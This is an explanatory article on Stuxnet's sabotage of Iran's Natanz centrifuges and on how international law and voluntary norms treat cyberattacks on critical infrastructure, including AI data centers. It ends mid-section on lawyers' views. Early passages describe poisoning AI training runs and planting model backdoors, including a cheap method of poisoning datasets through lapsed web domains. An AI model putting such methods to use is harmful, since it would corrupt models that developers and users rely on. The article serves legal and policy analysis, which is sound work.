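# Stuxnet and norms against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

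## Digital sabotage between states and the rules that apply to it

Digital sabotage is a covert operation through computers or networks that damages, disrupts or corrupts another party's equipment, data or work. States sabotaged one another in peacetime long before they had computers. In 1916, for example, German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbor while the United States was still neutral. The best-known digital case is Stuxnet, malware that wrecked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. In 2015 a UN expert group recommended that states not use digital means to damage one another's critical infrastructure (the facilities and systems whose failure would seriously harm society), but governments still disagree about how far that recommendation reaches. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence, where one open question is whether any agreed rule forbids a state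 from corrupting another's AI training run through a network.

An AI data center uses specialized chips to train AI models or to answer users' requests with trained models. During training, thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. An attacker who interrupts a running model causes a temporary outage, but a fault planted during training can pass into every copy of the model.

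*AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares such facilities with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. Some ways of attacking them take few resources. Research summarized in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* found that corrupting a large language model during training takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, regardless of the size of the training set. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, the international lawyer Kurosaki (2026) cites an experiment showing that researchers could have poisoned portions of the datasets behind major AI models for $60.

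### Spying, disruption and destruction

Spying copies information and leaves the target working. In 2015 hackers stole the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. Officials suspected China, and a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work". Disruption stops a service temporarily. In 2007, during a quarrel between Estonia and Russia, floods of junk traffic cut off Estonian government, bank and news websites. Russia denied involvement. Destructive attacks such as Stuxnet break things that then have to be repaired or replaced.

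Espionage and sabotage are easier to tell apart afterwards than during the intrusion. Someone who has broken into a power company's network may be there to read documents, or may be pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to be able to disrupt the system later. One target can also suffer both kinds of harm. In *Scenario 23*, a hypothetical case from NATO CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Tallinn, a state steals vaccine research data and also sends a flood of traffic to a hospital that does such research. *Scenario 23* assesses the theft and the flood separately.

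A poisoned training run fits none of the three categories well. The chips are intact and the data center stays online, but the attacker has spoiled a model that took months of work to produce, and the owner may go on to use it.

### How software breaks machines

Software can break a machine because software already controls it. In a factory, power station or enrichment plant, an industrial controller (a small, rugged computer wired to sensors, motors and valves) reads the sensors, applies its program and sets the speed of a motor or the position of a valve, many times a second. Operators usually watch a screen rather than the machine itself, and the numbers on the screen come from the controller.

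An attacker who rewrites the controller's program can drive the equipment past its physical limits while sending normal readings to the control room. Alarms and automatic shutdowns that rely on the same readings fail too. A purely mechanical safeguard, such as a pressure relief valve, still works.

An attacker can sabotage an industrial controller that isn't reachable from the internet. In NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, intelligence services compromise the supply chain of an industrial control system, use it to get into part of another country's power grid, and bring the grid down. AI data centers also use controllers for their cooling and electrical equipment, so a saboteur could attack that equipment instead of the data.

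### The legal thresholds

International lawyers classify hostile acts between states by gravity, and the victim has fewer options for responding to less serious acts. The gravest is an armed attack, which gives the victim a right of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. According to NATO CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, most commentators reserve the term for grave uses of force, typically those that kill or injure people or damage or destroy property. The test is the operation's "scale and effects", a phrase from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Denmark's government gave two examples in 2023: disabling an air traffic control system so that planes crash, and interfering with a power station's operating system to cause serious physical damage.

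A state may respond to an armed attack by different means from those used against it. Germany says that a country under digital attack may use all necessary and proportionate means to end it, which could include conventional weapons. The country must report its response to the UN Security Council. Australia and France would also act against an imminent attack, though France rejects force against a threat that is only possible.

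A use of force is a wider category. Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits it, and NATO CCDCOE's *Use of force* lists the exceptions: self-defense, Security Council authorization and the consent of the state on whose territory it happens. To decide whether a digital operation qualifies, governments mostly ask whether its effects resemble those of conventional weapons. France goes further and does not rule out counting an operation with no physical effects, such as one that penetrates military systems to weaken French defenses.

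States disagree about how a victim may respond to force too slight to be an armed attack. On the majority view, the victim may not reply with force but may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts directed at the responsible state to make it stop. These could include breaking into the attacker's servers to shut an operation down. The United States has consistently argued that any illegal use of force gives rise to a right of self-defense. It could therefore consider a military response lawful where Denmark would accept only a non-forcible one.

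Governments have rarely applied these categories to real cases. France noted in 2019 that no state had yet called a cyberattack against it an armed attack. Delerue (2020) observed that no state or international organization had publicly and unequivocally called a cyber operation even a use of force. Many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force, but Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen pointed out in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that no state has said so.

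In July 2025, states had a chance to put in writing when a digital operation amounts to force, as the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), the UN cyber talks open to all member states, finished its final report. Brazil, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wanted the report to address this, while Israel and Russia resisted, according to Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) in *International law*. The National (2026) reported that negotiators removed a proposed sentence on the point after objections.

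An operation that falls short of a use of force may still be a prohibited intervention, which means coercing another state in matters that are its own to decide, such as running its elections. Intervention is unlawful, so the victim may take countermeasures. In a Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen considered the case closest to the question here, a hypothetical American operation to poison the data on which Chinese developers train AI. They thought it was unlikely to be a use of force, and that whether it was an intervention would depend on the intended outcome. Corrupting the data to dictate China's actions might be coercive, but a carefully built operation that only impeded Chinese research might break no rule. They added that they were not advocating such operations.

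Their conclusion depends on there being no other rule that the operation breaks, and here governments are split. Many hold that a breach of sovereignty is unlawful in itself, even without force or coercion. Kurosaki divides the positions into three camps:

- France and the African Union, whose common position represents 55 states, hold that any unauthorized access by a state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful.
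- Japan and most Western states accept sovereignty as a rule but require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. These criteria come from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law.
- The United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule exists yet, and the United States has avoided committing itself. Both have intelligence agencies whose work abroad a strict rule would make unlawful.

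The three positions treat a poisoned training run differently. On the African Union's view, the break-in itself is a violation, and the victim may take countermeasures at once. On the second view, the victim must show a loss of functionality, but a model with a backdoor (hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger) may show no sign of one for months or years. On the British view, there is no violation without coercion, so a victim that was not coerced can only use retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts such as sanctions or the expulsion of diplomats) or plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril.

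Even the strictest view would not cover the $60 attack. An attacker using it would have bought lapsed web domains that the datasets still pointed to, and would never have entered the victim's network.

Kurosaki thinks that customary law, the binding law formed by what states consistently do and accept as law, is moving toward the strict view. That may be an accurate reading of recent government statements, but it rests on a small number of national positions. In *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Khotcholava (2026) put the number of states with published positions at only 37. The National reported more than 100, which probably includes countries that have spoken only through a joint position such as the African Union's. Two of the most capable cyber powers have not accepted the rule. As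 things stand, a state that secretly spoiled another's training run might have broken no rule that both governments recognize, although physically wrecking a data center would probably count as a use of force.

### Voluntary norms

States can still set expectations where the law gives no agreed answer. Osula and Rõigas (2016), in *International Cyber Norms*, use "norm" for any standard of appropriate behavior and distinguish legally binding norms from those that serve only as points of reference. The UN cyber norms are voluntary, and states reaffirmed in the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) that such norms do not replace or alter their obligations and rights under international law.

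A state may take countermeasures only in response to an unlawful act. If another state has breached only a voluntary norm, the victim may protest, expel diplomats or impose sanctions, all of which it could have done anyway. The norm does give the victim a standard to cite that the other side has endorsed, which should make it easier to win support from third countries.

Norms develop partly through repetition. Louise Marie Hurel, a contributor to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, describes UN diplomacy as building a system of references, in which a term gains weight each time a new resolution repeats it. Norms also develop through reactions to breaches. France cited violations of the norms when it first publicly named the state behind a cyber operation, and Czechia has done the same.

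A state's own conduct can undercut what its diplomats say. Mazarr, Frederick and colleagues (2022) warned in the RAND study *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace* that wider use of offensive cyber tools by the United States or its allies would suggest that nobody reliably observes norms in this area. When the American delegation condemned China at the UN in February 2025 for pre-positioning in critical infrastructure, China's delegation asked whether the United States would assure the world that it had never done so itself.

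The effect of a breach on a rule also depends on how the state explains its conduct. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a breach does not by itself weaken a customary rule, but that a claim to have acted lawfully can. Kurosaki applies this to espionage, arguing that China's denial of the theft of US personnel records left the rule's authority intact. Similar reasoning should hold for voluntary norms. It is less useful for covert sabotage, where the attacker may neither admit nor deny the attack and the victim may prefer to keep quiet, leaving other governments no statement to interpret.

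Some norms are also easier to establish than others. Mazarr and colleagues looked at other fields and found that effective norms tend to be simple, carry emotional force and concern risks to innocent life. A rule against cutting the power to hospitals has all three qualities, while a rule against tampering with training data has very little of any of them so far.

### Attribution

Laws and norms do little to restrain an attacker whom the victim cannot identify. Attribution means establishing, and sometimes publicly stating, which state was behind an operation. Investigators can often trace an intrusion to a particular machine, but the attacker may have hijacked that machine in a third country and used another group's tools. Investigators must then link the machine to a person and that person to a government.

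The last step is a legal problem as well as a technical one. France, for example, holds a state responsible for private hackers only if they act on its instructions or orders, or under its control. Some states exploit this gap. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that delegates at a UN meeting in July 2026 described the use of proxies for plausible deniability.

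Good evidence often comes from a government's own spying, which it is reluctant to expose. This contributes to a long-running dispute that Gronke and Steinbrecher trace through the OEWG's sessions. Russia and Iran insist that no one should accuse a state without technical evidence. Australia, Denmark and France reply that international law does not require a state to publish the evidence behind an accusation.

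The first difficulty with sabotage is noticing it. A blackout is obvious, but a training run can produce a disappointing model for many ordinary reasons, so developers whose data an intruder has altered may spend weeks checking their own work for bugs.

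## The Stuxnet attack on the Natanz enrichment plant

Attackers used Stuxnet against the Natanz plant from about 2007 to 2010. Centrifuges there often broke, so the engineers had little reason to suspect sabotage. Symantec, an American security company, did much of the early analysis. Its researchers McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the oldest version they could analyze was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. Stuxnet may not have been the first program of its kind. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026) describes malware, now called fast16, that corrupted calculations.

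Until 2009 the attackers tried to break centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them, and after that by changing how fast they spun.

### Why Iran's centrifuges broke so easily

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 percent of the lighter uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with a few percent uranium-235, and bombs need far more. To enrich uranium in a centrifuge, operators first turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. They feed the gas into a tall, thin tube called a rotor, which spins at around 63,000 revolutions a minute. The spinning presses the heavier molecules slightly harder against the wall, so the gas near the middle ends up with a little more uranium-235.

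A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so a plant links many of them into a cascade. Each stage passes its enriched gas forward and its depleted gas back. At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, with fresh gas entering at the tenth. Eighteen cascades made up a module of 2,952 centrifuges.

Iran's IR-1 centrifuge descends from a European design of the late 1960s or early 1970s that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the German control-system specialist Langner (2013) estimates that the IR-1 achieves at best half its theoretical performance. He thinks Iran lowered the gas pressure to protect the rotors, which reduced output. Even so, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),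 the UN body whose inspectors visit Natanz, put the failure rate at up to 10 percent a year.

Iran could tolerate IR-1 centrifuge failures because it built the machines faster than they broke, and because a protection system kept a cascade running when machines in it broke. Every centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast-acting valves. When a rotor started to wobble, the system shut the valves within milliseconds to isolate that machine before a burst of hot gas from the crash could wreck its neighbors.

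Shutting off several centrifuges in one stage raised the pressure, because the same amount of gas had fewer machines to flow through. Iran's engineers therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve that vented the excess into a dump tank. Langner considers the protection system indispensable to Iran's program, and the attackers targeted it first.

### Raising the gas pressure

The early version of Stuxnet took over the industrial controllers that ran the protection system. Each of them handled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. Most of the time the malware passed signals between the controller's own program and the valves and sensors without changing them. Symantec worked out what happened during an attack:

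1. The malware waited about 30 days for the enrichment process to settle.
2. It recorded the normal sensor readings. Langner puts the length of the recording at 21 seconds.
3. It replayed the recording in a loop, so the control room and the alarm software received normal readings throughout.
4. It shut the valves on most of the centrifuges outside the stage where fresh gas entered.
5. It let the pressure build up, for two hours at most, and then reset everything and went back to waiting.

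In each cascade, the malware cut off 110 of the 164 centrifuges. Gas kept flowing into the other 54, and the exhaust valves that should have relieved the pressure stayed shut. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware kept the valves shut by falsifying the pressure readings.

The attack was set to stop once the pressure near the feed stage reached five times its normal value. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that specializes in nuclear proliferation, explains the physics behind this threshold in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The normal gas pressure at the rotor wall is about 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure at sea level is 760). Five times that is 100 to 150 torr, and at room temperature uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130. If solid material sticks unevenly to the rotor wall, the rotor wobbles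 until it damages its bearings or hits the casing.

Of the 54 open machines, 24 were in the feed stage and would probably have survived because the pressure rose more slowly there. That left up to 30 centrifuges that could break, about 18 percent of the cascade. The institute also thought that the gas trapped inside the 110 isolated machines would heat up and might damage some of them.

Langner doubts that the attackers wanted the gas to solidify. Solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers examining the wreckage would have found the cause fairly easily. The code monitored the centrifuges closely and seems to have been able to stop the attack early, so he infers that the aim was to strain the rotors and make them fail sooner, perhaps well after the attack had ended.

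Nobody outside the operation knows whether the attack worked. The institute found a few hints that it did. During the plant's first phase, up to 20 percent of its centrifuges crashed, close to the 18 percent in the institute's calculation. In 2007, and again from late 2008, the plant used more raw gas than it should have for the enriched uranium it produced. Output per machine also fell sharply in late 2008. But the plant was new, with an unreliable design and inexperienced operators, so I would expect many of the same symptoms without any malware.

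### Changing the rotor speed

In 2009 the attackers switched to targeting the controllers that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. Albright and colleagues describe a two-part cycle. The malware commanded the motors up toward 1,410 hertz (revolutions per second) for 15 minutes, then restored normal operation. About 27 days later it commanded them down toward 2 hertz for 50 minutes, then back up to 1,064 hertz, the IR-1's nominal speed. The cycle began again after another 27 days.

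An increase from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz may not sound like much, but it took the rotor close to its breaking point. The wall of a spinning tube moves at

v = π × d × f

where d is the diameter and f the number of revolutions per second. For a rotor about 0.1 meters wide, that gives 334 meters per second at 1,064 hertz and 443 meters per second at 1,410. The stress that the spinning puts on a thin tube is the density of the material times the square of the wall speed. So the stress rises by a factor of (443/334)², or about 1.76, an increase of roughly three quarters. Iran often ran its machines more slowly, at about 1,007 hertz, to reduce breakage. Starting from there, the stress would nearly double.

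The IR-1's aluminum tubes can withstand a wall speed of about 440 to 450 meters per second. Albright and Stricker (2010) therefore write in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* that the rotor would probably fly apart at 1,410 hertz.

Slowing down is dangerous because a long rotor vibrates violently at certain speeds, called critical speeds. The IR-1 normally runs above several of these, so it has to pass through them every time it slows down and speeds up again. Any gas left inside during the slowdown can also unbalance the rotor.

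How far the speeds changed is less clear. Albright and colleagues point out that 15 minutes may have been too short to reach 1,410 hertz, and that the rotors may have lost less than 200 hertz in the 50 minutes of slowing. They would then still have been turning at more than 850 hertz and might not have passed through some of the critical speeds. Langner assumes that the rotors almost stopped, but he still doesn't expect one run to have destroyed a whole cascade, since the attackers bothered to program a different attack for the following month.

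Langner says that only Stuxnet's pressure attack played back recorded readings, although many accounts say that this happened during the later attack on rotor speed. The later version suspended the controller's normal program. Screens showing the rotor speed read it from the controller's memory, which had stopped updating, so they kept showing the last normal value. This method was cruder than playback and easier to discover. Langner says that staff could have heard 164 centrifuges winding down if they had taken off their ear protection.

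The attackers also did not disable the protection system this time, although they already had the code to do so. Langner takes this as more evidence that they wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and frustrate the engineers without causing a catastrophe. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the attackers changed methods to destroy more machines. Both could be right. The change made the damage easier to see, because Iran now had to remove centrifuges in numbers that inspectors could count.

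### The damage inspectors recorded

The IAEA reported every few months on how many cascades Iran had installed and how many were enriching uranium. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz in November 2009, the highest number up to then. Albright and colleagues found the trouble concentrated in the second of the plant's modules, A26:

| IAEA data for | Cascades enriching | Cascades under vacuum, without gas | Cascades disconnected |
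| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | at most 1 | 11 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that they had broken. Normal wear would explain far fewer failures. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, a plant with 8,692 centrifuges would lose about 170 in ten weeks.

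The Langner Group, Langner's consulting firm, cited a more exact figure of 984 centrifuges, or six cascades of 164. This is consistent with Langner's finding that the speed attack could have synchronized up to six cascades, though it may be a coincidence. Other counts are higher. *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, Bob's article in the Jerusalem Post, reports around 2,000 ruined centrifuges.

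Natanz produced more enriched uranium during these months, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that Stuxnet did serious harm. Its production rate rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed up afterwards. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, Albright and Walrond (2011) calculated that the average output per centrifuge rose from 0.64 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year at the end of October 2009 to 0.92 at the end of January 2010.

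Part of the explanation is that 12 cascades in A26 were already without gas in November, as the table shows, and the 11 that Iran disconnected probably came from among them. Centrifuges usually keep spinning under vacuum, so the malware could have broken these, but losing them would not have reduced output because they weren't producing anything at the time.

That doesn't explain why output rose. Albright and Walrond suggest that the cascades still running, most of them in the plant's older module, had always been the better ones. This could explain a higher average, but losing weak machines can't by itself raise total output. Iran's engineers presumably also got more out of the cascades they kept running.

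The centrifuges in A26 may instead have broken because of badly made parts. Albright and colleagues thought it odd that bad parts would affect the second module more than the first, and that the machines would have run for so long before failing. Their own case also had a gap, because the speed attack only worked on motors with power supplies from two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish, and nobody could confirm that Natanz used them. Even the IAEA didn't know which power supplies the plant had.

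However, Stuxnet's code contained the number 1,064, the same figure that an official who followed the Iranian program had given the institute as the IR-1's nominal speed in 2008, two years before outsiders knew of Stuxnet. Iran's president also acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. I think Stuxnet almost certainly targeted the IR-1 and likely broke most of the 1,000 machines, but the inspectors' data can't distinguish the centrifuges it broke from ordinary failures.

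### How much time Iran lost

Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from nothing to more than five years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* quotes the high figure from the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab. Langner estimates two years. He adds that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would not have caused a longer delay, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 machines running and another 5,000 in stock. He compares this to Pakistan, which lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

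In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Barzashka, then at King's College London, called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". She relied on IAEA inventories, which showed the plant's performance improving from year to year throughout the period. She thought Stuxnet might even have helped Iran, because Iran learned to protect its facilities better while the rest of the world believed its program had suffered a major setback.

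The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, quoted the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet caused "only a temporary slow-down" at best. It noted that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium kept growing, so Stuxnet didn't stop the program, but Barzashka concedes that the program could have grown faster without it. The number of centrifuges actually enriching uranium is a better guide to what was lost. According to Albright and Walrond, it reached 5,000 in the spring of 2009, dropped below 4,000 around the end of that year, and didn't reach about 6,000 until late 2010 or early 2011. The plant's expansion therefore stalled for about a year and a half.

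This is close to Langner's two years, though some of the stall may have had other causes. Production of enriched uranium was rising for much of that time, so the delay measured in enriched uranium must have been much shorter. None of these figures supports an estimate of five years.

Stuxnet may also have worn out centrifuges without breaking them. In the year to autumn 2011, Iran needed 5,860 centrifuges to make as much enriched uranium as about 4,820 would have made the year before, an increase of 22 percent. Albright and Walrond list such wear as one possible reason, along with others such as age and poor manufacturing. Sanctions had left Iran short of the special steel for the IR-1's flexible joints, so broken centrifuges may have been harder to replace in the long run than Langner's stock figures suggest.

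### How the malware got in and got out

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. The 2007 version of Stuxnet could hardly spread on its own, because it traveled only inside project files for the software engineers use to program Siemens controllers. Langner concludes that someone must have brought it to the plant on a portable computer or a USB stick.

The 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet could copy themselves over local networks and USB sticks. They exploited Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and some used stolen digital certificates to pass as legitimate software. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost the person who used to carry the malware in, or couldn't reach the people who installed the motor controls.

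Stuxnet recorded every computer it infected, which let Symantec trace how the later versions had spread. From 3,280 samples, its researchers reconstructed about 12,000 infections, all of which led back to five organizations with a presence in Iran. The attackers had infected these organizations between June 2009 and May 2010, some more than once. Langner thinks the attackers targeted contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's and who would eventually connect their own laptops to its equipment.

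Because Stuxnet copied itself from computer to computer, it also spread far beyond Iran. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, found it and alerted the rest of the industry. By the end of September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, with about 60 percent of them in Iran. The true number was probably higher, since the count covered only machines that could contact the attackers' servers.

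American officials told the New York Times in June 2012 that a programming error had let the malware jump from the centrifuge controls to an engineer's laptop, and that it got out when the engineer later went online. They suspected that the Israelis had modified the code. D'Ascanio (2015) reprints long excerpts from the newspaper's article in a legal case study for the International Committee of the Red Cross.

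Langner says this cannot be true, because an infected controller held only the code for attacking centrifuges and could not infect a computer. In his account, contractors picked up Stuxnet on their laptops and carried it to their other clients, whose own contractors spread it further, and it also spread through remote connections between company networks. I find his account more convincing, because anyone with a copy of the malware can check it and because Symantec also attributed the spread to contacts between partner organizations. Langner adds that infected computers sent their names and addresses to the attackers, who therefore probably expected the spread and wanted to track it.

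### Precision

Almost none of these infections harmed machinery. Before attacking, the early version checked whether the equipment around it matched a description of Natanz. It looked for modules numbered A21 to A28, each with up to 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The later version looked for enough power supplies of two particular makes, driving motors at speeds typical of a centrifuge. If these conditions weren't met, the industrial controllers kept working as before. No confirmed case of physical damage outside Natanz has become public.

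The attackers also put some limits on Stuxnet's spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the malware had a built-in expiry date of June 24, 2012.

Stuxnet damaged only very specific equipment but spread much more widely. Tens of thousands of computer owners had to remove it, and at first they could not rule out that they were the target. The attackers also had no way to stop it. According to Langner, the malware contained nothing that could disable its code once it was on a controller, and in August 2010 Iran cut the connection to the servers the attackers had been using to monitor and update it.

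Anyone could now study the code. Langner argued that only the target was specific to Natanz and that the methods would work elsewhere. He worried more about power and chemical plants, which use standardized equipment in many places, than about another attack on an enrichment plant.

### Who built it

Investigators can't tell from the code who wrote it, but they can narrow the list of suspects. Symantec guessed that the work might have taken five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers and managers. The attackers knew the layout of a secret plant down to individual valves. Langner believes they must also have tested Stuxnet on a working IR-1 cascade filled with uranium hexafluoride, which very few governments and no criminal group could have arranged.

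Participants in the program told The New York Times that the United States and Israel developed Stuxnet in an operation called Olympic Games, which began under President George W. Bush and which President Obama accelerated. The National Security Agency and a secret Israeli unit wrote the malware together. They tested it on centrifuges that Libya had bought from Khan's network and handed over after giving up its nuclear weapons program in 2003. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said of the attack that "somebody crossed the Rubicon", but he did not identify the attacker.

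The Libyan centrifuges fit Langner's deduction about testing well, though he wrote a year after the article and may have had it in mind. Some of the article's dates conflict with other evidence. It traces the operation to 2006, but McDonald and colleagues found signs of development in 2005. It also reports that the malware knocked out nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, within weeks of its discovery, but the inspectors' data put the loss at least half a year earlier. The officials were wrong, or at least vague, on these points, which is a reason to be careful with their chronology. I don't think this undermines their main claim, which later reporting from other sources supports.

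Neither government has formally accepted responsibility. Six years after the discovery, Vice noted that no country had done so, although the two were widely assumed to be behind it.

Later reporting mostly concerns the role of the Netherlands. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help in 2004. In their account, an Iranian engineer working for the Dutch got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic, collected information that the developers needed and later helped deliver the malware.

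In January 2024, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant corrected part of this story after a two-year investigation by Modderkolk. It reported that a Dutch engineer named Erik van Sabben had brought Stuxnet into the plant in 2007. Its sources included 19 people from the Dutch intelligence services. The AIVD had recruited van Sabben in 2005, when he was doing business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). He later died in a motorcycle crash near his home in Dubai.

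One source told de Volkskrant that the malware was on a water pump that van Sabben installed. Langner objected that a water pump can't carry a copy of Stuxnet, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility*. Van Sabben might still have used the pump as an excuse to be there and brought the malware on a laptop or a USB stick, but this is a guess. Hayden told the newspaper that he couldn't confirm the pump story because the matter was still classified. Another source quoted Hayden as saying that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion, a figure that malware researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted.

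The basic claim that a person carried the early version into the plant is easier to believe, because Langner had reached the same conclusion from the code more than ten years earlier. Van Sabben may not have known what he was carrying. De Volkskrant reported that the Dutch government didn't know either, and several members of parliament called for an investigation. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that the Dutch services could not plausibly have acted alone.

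## How governments reacted to Stuxnet

Governments said little in public about Stuxnet, and very little of that was about law. Iran changed its account several times and apparently waited until September 2012 to call the operation unlawful in an international forum. The United States and Israel never formally admitted to it. By contrast, most international lawyers who examined the case thought it was a use of force. This difference matters for customary law because an attack that no government condemns may be easier to repeat.

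### Iran's changing account

Baezner and Robin (2018), in *Stuxnet*, date the first official admission to September 2010, when Iranian officials said a virus had infected some employees' computers at the Bushehr nuclear power plant and blamed Western countries. But a foreign ministry spokesman denied any damage at the plant and called the reports propaganda. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said all attempts to infect Iranian computers had failed, according to Kyiv Post's *Atomic chief*.

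In November, Iran stopped enriching uranium at Natanz without giving a reason, perhaps to clear the malware out of the plant. Salehi then conceded that a virus had reached nuclear installations. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad went further and said that Iran's enemies had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, portrays this as both an attempt to play down the damage and an unusual admission from a government that revealed little about its nuclear program.

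None of these statements took a legal position, which frustrated specialists. Colonel Gary Brown, an American military lawyer, complained in 2011 about Iran's "non-position". *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, by Carpenter and Grufman, excerpts an article in which he wrote that lawyers finally had a well-documented cyberattack to analyze, but the victim had passed up its chance to complain.

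At a UN meeting on nuclear terrorism on September 28, 2012, Iranian Foreign Minister Salehi called cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear facilities a "manifestation of nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The Israeli news site Ynetnews reported that he wanted the Security Council to act against the states responsible for the cyberattacks, other sabotage and the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists. He did not name those states.

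Salehi also spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mainly developing countries that Iran chaired at the time. The group considered any attack on a peaceful nuclear facility a grave violation of international law and saw an urgent need for a new treaty to prohibit such attacks. States often write treaties to reinforce rules they already accept, so the call for a new one doesn't necessarily show that existing law was unclear.

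The Security Council was unlikely to help because the United States could veto any resolution and the Council had demanded in 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment. By the time of the speech, it had imposed four rounds of sanctions to enforce that demand.

### The suspected attackers and the bystanders

More than a year after the discovery of Stuxnet, American civilian and military leaders still refused to confirm or deny that the United States was involved. Stars and Stripes' *Cone of Silence Surrounds U.S. Cyberwarfare* (2011) contrasted this silence with the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, about which sources in Washington began giving out details within hours.

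Washington was more forthcoming about the killing of four Iranian scientists than about Stuxnet. It denied any part in the killings, while Israel declined to comment, Capital FM (2012) reported. The officials who described the Stuxnet operation to The New York Times in June 2012 spoke anonymously.

Russia had a direct interest because it had built the Bushehr nuclear plant. In January 2011 its ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, said that Stuxnet could have caused a new Chernobyl and called on the alliance to investigate. His warning was exaggerated, because the malware attacked only equipment configured like that at Natanz. He was objecting on safety grounds and did not say whether the attack was a use of force.

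Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran alongside the United States, Russia and China, and wanted it to stop enriching uranium. None of the three European governments publicly described Stuxnet as a use of force.

At the meeting where Salehi spoke, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon warned instead that terrorists might acquire nuclear materials, according to UN News' *UN officials call for stronger global measures to counter nuclear terrorism* (2012). In the IAEA's *Statement at UN Secretary General's High-Level Meeting On Countering Nuclear Terrorism*, Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, said national governments had the primary responsibility for nuclear security. This advice is sensible for preventing theft and smuggling, but it does little to help a government that says another state has sabotaged its plant.

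Earlier that month, Iran's new atomic energy chief, Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, who had survived an assassination attempt, had accused the IAEA of indifference to nuclear terrorism. He also insisted that the cyberattacks, industrial sabotage and explosives had all failed, as Radio Zamaneh's *Iran accuses IAEA of being exploited by terrorists* reported. Within one month, Iran had described the attacks as both a grave crime and a failure.

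### The lawyers' view

Lawyers began to classify Stuxnet within months of its discovery. Opinio Juris' *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?* (2011) rejected the defense that Stuxnet was ordinary espionage, since the malware had degraded the equipment it infected. The article leaned toward calling it a use of force but called the issue debatable.

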